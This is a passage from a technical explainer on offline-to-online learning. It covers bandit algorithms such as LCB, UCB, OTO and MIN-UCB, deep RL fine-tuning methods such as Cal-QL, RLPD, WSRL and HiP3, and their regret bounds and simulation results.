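| Balanced | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Skewed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Skewed | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Skewed | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

LCB's bounds grow in proportion to T because it doesn't explore and can repeat the same mistake in every round. UCB's bounds grow like √T over long runs. With balanced data, LCB has no advantage for any number of rounds. With skewed data, LCB's bound against the logging policy is smaller than UCB's for about the first 6,000 rounds, because LCB avoids the nine scarce arms, as the logging policy mostly did, whereas UCB starts by trying them.

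### Spending an exploration budget

An operator may not know how long a policy will stay in use, or whether the old data include a good arm. The algorithm OTO (for "offline to online") handles this with a budget like that of Conservative UCB, but it uses the LCB arm as its baseline. The size of the budget depends on how uncertain the old data leave the logging policy's value:

β = (√m₁ + … + √m_K)/m · √(2 ln(K/δ)).

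This is the average width of the arms' confidence intervals, weighted by how often the logging policy chose each arm. If two arms have 900 and 100 old samples and δ = 0.05, it is (30 + 10)/1,000 × 2.72, or about 0.11. With 90 and 10 samples, it would be 0.34.

When T is known, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Find the arm with the highest lower bound in the old data. Subtract αβ from that bound to get a benchmark γ, where α is a number the user chooses.
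2. In each round, update the confidence bounds with old and new data together. If a lower bound would fall, keep its earlier value.
3. Calculate the budget. For each earlier UCB play, and for the one now proposed, add that arm's lower bound minus γ. Add αβ for each earlier LCB play and for each round still to come after this one.
4. If the budget is positive, play the UCB arm. Otherwise, play the LCB arm.

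Suppose A succeeded in 60% of its 900 old trials and B in 55% of its 100, and α is 0.2. A has the higher lower bound, 0.555, so γ is 0.533. B has the higher upper bound, 0.686 against 0.645, so B is the UCB choice. B's lower bound is only 0.414, so trying it uses 0.119 of the budget, while each future play of A adds 0.022. With six rounds or fewer, the budget is too small to try B. With seven, the learner can try B once, in the first round. With 100, it can try B about 16 times if B's average stays the same, and after that it plays only A.

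Conservative UCB must build up enough reward before it explores, while OTO can explore earlier by counting on the reward from later LCB plays. Early exploration is more useful because the learner has more rounds left to use the results. But the learner may fall well behind the logging policy at first, so OTO doesn't suit an operator who must meet a limit in every round.

A larger α allows more exploration and makes OTO behave more like UCB. If α is zero, the budget is never positive and OTO is simply LCB. With probability at least 1 − 2Tδ, its regret against the logging policy over all T rounds is at most

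T·(1 + α)·β,

and its regret against the best arm is at most

Σ Δᵢ·max(4 ln(K/δ)/Δᵢ² − mᵢ, 0) + 12K·ln(K/δ)/(αβ) + K,

where the sum is over the inferior arms and Δᵢ is arm i's gap. Apart from constants, the first bound matches LCB's, and the second is UCB's plus an extra loss caused by the budget. That extra loss grows only logarithmically with T if δ shrinks like 1/T².

The constants are too large for the guarantee to be useful in a small problem. With 1,000 new patients, δ must be far below 0.05 for the stated probability to be meaningful. If δ is one in a million, β rises to 0.22, and the first bound allows about 260 fewer recoveries than under the logging policy. The extra loss in the second bound is about 8,000, which is more than the number of patients.

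The simulations are more encouraging. Sentenac and colleagues used 20 arms, with 200 logged samples for each of the first ten and none for the other ten. When the sampled arms all had a mean of 0.5 and the unsampled arms 0.25, LCB did best, and OTO explored briefly before settling on the LCB arm. They then raised one unsampled arm's mean to 0.75. LCB still beat UCB over 200 rounds, which was too short for UCB to benefit from exploring, but UCB did far better over 2,000. OTO switched to LCB in the 200-round runs but not in the 2,000-round runs.

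If T is unknown, OTO starts by assuming two rounds and doubles that number each time the rounds run out. As a result, it explores in bursts. It also loses additional reward when UCB would have been better, because it plays cautiously under each of the shorter assumed lengths.

In a test on real advertising data, each arm was a model that chose which advertisement to display. The logged data came from one model already in use. On a held-out part of the log, a new model had a lower prediction error than the old one (0.57 against 0.67), but on an unbiased sample its error was higher (0.64 against 0.39). Choosing the new model from the log alone would therefore have been a mistake, and in the simulated deployment it did consistently worse than UCB, LCB and OTO. OTO came close to the better of UCB and LCB in runs of both 3,000 and 300,000 displays.

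### Learning across similar actions

The budget can also work when actions share features. Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, presented LinOtO, which extends OTO to linear bandits with d features. The main new step is a proof that the LCB action is still a safe baseline. With high probability, its mean reward is at most 2S below the logging policy's, where S grows like d/√m. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, which helps when there are thousands of actions and few features.

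LinOtO's regret against the best action also depends on how many directions in feature space the old data cover poorly. Old records of one action can therefore reduce the number of trials needed for another. Unlike OTO's budget, LinOtO's includes only past rounds, so LinOtO tends to start cautiously.

In simulations with 100 actions, 20 features and 100 old samples from ten inferior actions, LinOtO stayed close to the linear version of LCB over 1,000 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds it found better actions, and its regret levelled off, as UCB's did. But Chandak and colleagues set α to 0.0001, and the theory may explain why they needed such a small value. With δ = 0.05, S is about 8 here, even though the theory assumes mean rewards between 0 and 1. Reducing S to 0.1 would take more than 600,000 old samples.

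### When old data help

An easier way to use old data is a warm start, in which an ordinary bandit algorithm counts the old samples as its own. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History*, proved that an amount of old data logarithmic in the number of rounds, T, can reduce regret from logarithmic to constant. UCB needs a number of pulls proportional to ln T to rule out an inferior arm, and if the old data already contain those pulls, it needs few more.

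The same point follows from OTO's second guarantee, which subtracts mᵢ from the number of pulls each inferior arm needs, so the logged pulls that count are those of inferior arms. If experts always chose the best arm, their records are ideal for making one safe choice with LCB but hardly reduce the exploration UCB has to do, because UCB still has to test every other arm.

All of this assumes that the arms haven't changed. If the old patients were younger, a drug's old success rate may be higher than its present one. Cheung and Lyu (2024) proved in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that without a useful limit on the size of such shifts, no algorithm can improve on UCB, however much old data it has. An algorithm that relies on the old data does well only if they are accurate, which can't be determined from those data alone.

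If the learner knows a limit V on the shift, the MIN-UCB algorithm can use it. For each arm, it calculates one upper bound from the new data and another from all the data, with an allowance for the shift, and uses the lower one. Suppose an arm has 1,000 old pulls and 100 new ones, with the same average in both. With two arms and δ = 0.05, the bound from the new data is 0.136 above the average. The bound from all the data is 0.041 above it, plus an allowance of V × 1,000/1,100. If V is 0.05, the total is 0.086, so the old data lower the bound. If V is 0.2, the total is 0.22, so MIN-UCB uses the bound from the new data alone. Even with V at 0.05, the old data stop lowering the bound after about 330 new pulls.

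Some shifts between the logged data and the live environment are useful. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) includes a case where the logged data overstate the best arm's mean and understate the others', which makes the best arm easier to identify.

### Why performance drops when fine-tuning begins

In deep reinforcement learning, the usual approach is to train a policy and a value network on old data, then continue training them on new experience, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often makes the policy much worse at first. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a simulated hopper trained with IQL lost much of its performance at the start of fine-tuning. It later recovered, and by the end of a million steps it performed better than before fine-tuning.

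*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced the drop in performance of one method, CQL, to excessive pessimism. Suppose the pretrained policy's action is worth 10, but CQL values it at 3. During fine-tuning, the learner tries another action, worth only 5, and the new data raise that action's estimate to 5. The better action's estimate is still 3, so the policy switches to the worse one.

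This doesn't contradict the guarantee for pessimism, which only ensured a value of at least 3. The same thing can happen in a bandit if a good arm has few pulls and therefore a low lower bound. A pessimistic estimate only guarantees that the value won't fall below that estimate, so a very low estimate allows a large drop.

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, prevents estimates from becoming too low. CQL pushes down Q(s, a) for the actions its policy favours. Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) in that term with

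max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)),

where V^μ(s) is the logging policy's value in state s. Once an estimate falls below V^μ(s), the term no longer pushes it down. If the logging policy's value in the example is 6, the good action's estimate stays near 6 or above, and the action worth 5 isn't tempting.

Nakamoto and colleagues tested this on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes and handling objects. The table gives average scores out of 100 and average regret during fine-tuning, where 1 is worst.

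| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC without pessimism | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Hybrid RL | no pretraining | 24 | 0.82 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Some failures were more severe than the averages suggest. CQL's score on turning a pen in a robot hand fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Calibration helped most when the old data were narrow. With varied data, CQL's estimates were already high enough, and the two methods performed about equally.

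### Keeping the old data or discarding them

Hybrid reinforcement learning avoids the drop by skipping pretraining. The learner starts from scratch and trains on old and new data together. In theory it needs no pessimism, because it can correct its overestimates by acting on them. Its regret over K episodes of H steps is at most of order

C·H·√(dK),

up to logarithmic factors, where C measures how well the old data cover the best policy and d measures the complexity of the value functions. Nakamoto and colleagues proved that an idealised version of Cal-QL has a bound no worse than this, and a better one if the logging policy is nearly optimal.

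RLPD, introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), is the best-known practical method for training a new policy online while reusing logged data. It draws half of every training batch from the old data and half from the new. With a million old records and 10,000 new ones, sampling uniformly from the combined data would make only about 1% of each batch new. RLPD also makes many updates per step and normalises the value network's internal signals to keep training stable. It has no pretrained policy to damage, but it starts out performing as badly as any untrained policy. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital that already has a good treatment policy.

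Keeping a large dataset also slows training, and continuing to train pessimistically on it can limit final performance. But discarding the data can make performance collapse. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several methods on a simulated kitchen task without their old data. CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered, while Cal-QL recovered but barely improved on its starting level.

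When a pretrained policy starts learning live, it can suffer unlearning, a temporary drop in performance, or forgetting, after which recovery is nearly impossible. The learner estimates the value of each new step partly from its estimate for the next state, and pretraining has made those estimates very low for unfamiliar actions. Each update therefore spreads low values to the states the learner now visits, and by the time the estimates recover, the policy has lost what it had learned.

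The remedy, WSRL, first runs the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps, so that the value networks have a sample of what the policy encounters before any updates begin. It then discards the old data and trains with SAC, using ten value networks and four updates per step. Without the initial 5,000 steps, WSRL did worse or gave much less consistent results in three environments. Even with them, performance dips at first, but it recovers quickly.

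Zhou and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to insert a plastic block with pegs into matching holes. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes, including 11 spent collecting initial data, WSRL succeeded in all 20. *SERL* (2024), robot software built on RLPD, also had the old data but no pretrained policy, and it failed every attempt after 50 minutes. These results come from one task, and a policy with a true success rate of 86% would succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

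Neither approach is best on every task. In a comparison on simulated tasks, WSRL easily beat RLPD at crossing a large maze but lost by a wide margin at moving a ball with a robot hand. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains such reversals by comparing the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the dataset. Fine-tuning should stay close to the policy if the policy has the higher return, and the learner should keep training on the dataset if the dataset does.

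They tested this rule on 63 combinations of dataset, task and pretraining method, comparing the best method of each type.

- When the pretrained policy was better, staying close to it won in 24 of 32 cases.
- When the data were better, keeping them won in 19 of 23 cases. In 13 of those 23, resetting the networks to random values beat starting from the pretrained ones.
- When the two were about equal, the methods tied in only two of eight cases, though most of the differences were small.

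The opposite of the prediction occurred in only three cases. The rule is easy to apply, but measuring the pretrained policy's return requires running the policy, which may be risky.

Researchers have since looked for other ways to protect what the learner already knows. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value network and trains it before fine-tuning begins, so that it can adapt to new data without disrupting the policy. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that use a flow model to imitate recorded actions. If the old data are gone, continued imitation makes the model copy the learner's own recent actions, which become less and less varied. Freezing the model after pretraining substantially improved three methods across seven groups of OGBench tasks.

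### What carries over from bandits

The two measures of regret also apply to policies in an MDP. Li and colleagues measure how far performance falls below the better of the pretrained policy and the dataset's average, which is close to regret against the logging policy. Coverage matters in both settings, as the bound for hybrid reinforcement learning shows. When states and actions fit in a table, the budget also has a rigorous counterpart in StepMix, which can take its baseline from logged data and explore only as far as its lower bounds allow.

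With neural networks, the budget is only an analogy, because nobody has lower bounds that reliably hold. Fine-tuning can also change estimates that the old data had made accurate, because a network update based on one action can affect the estimates for all of them. OTO doesn't have this problem, because pulling one arm in an ordinary bandit leaves the estimates for the others unchanged.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces HiP3, which combines a bandit algorithm with deep networks. HiP3 trains a pool of policies on old data, ranging from optimistic ones that favour high predicted reward to pessimistic ones that avoid uncertain predictions. In one example, the pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the optimistic one did best when the physics and rewards changed. HiP3 therefore waits until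 fine-tuning to choose between policies. At every step, a linear version of UCB selects one based on the current state, and only that policy is updated.

After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on 12 unchanged locomotion tasks and 77.3 on altered ones, while Cal-QL averaged 65.7 and 44.3. MBPO, which learned from scratch with a model of the environment, scored higher than Cal-QL, at 71.9 and 59.4, so pretraining on old data is not always an advantage.

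UCB's regret guarantee doesn't cover this use because the arms are policies that change as they train, and each choice affects the next state, while the bandit algorithm learns only from the immediate reward. HiP3's performance still drops at the start of fine-tuning.
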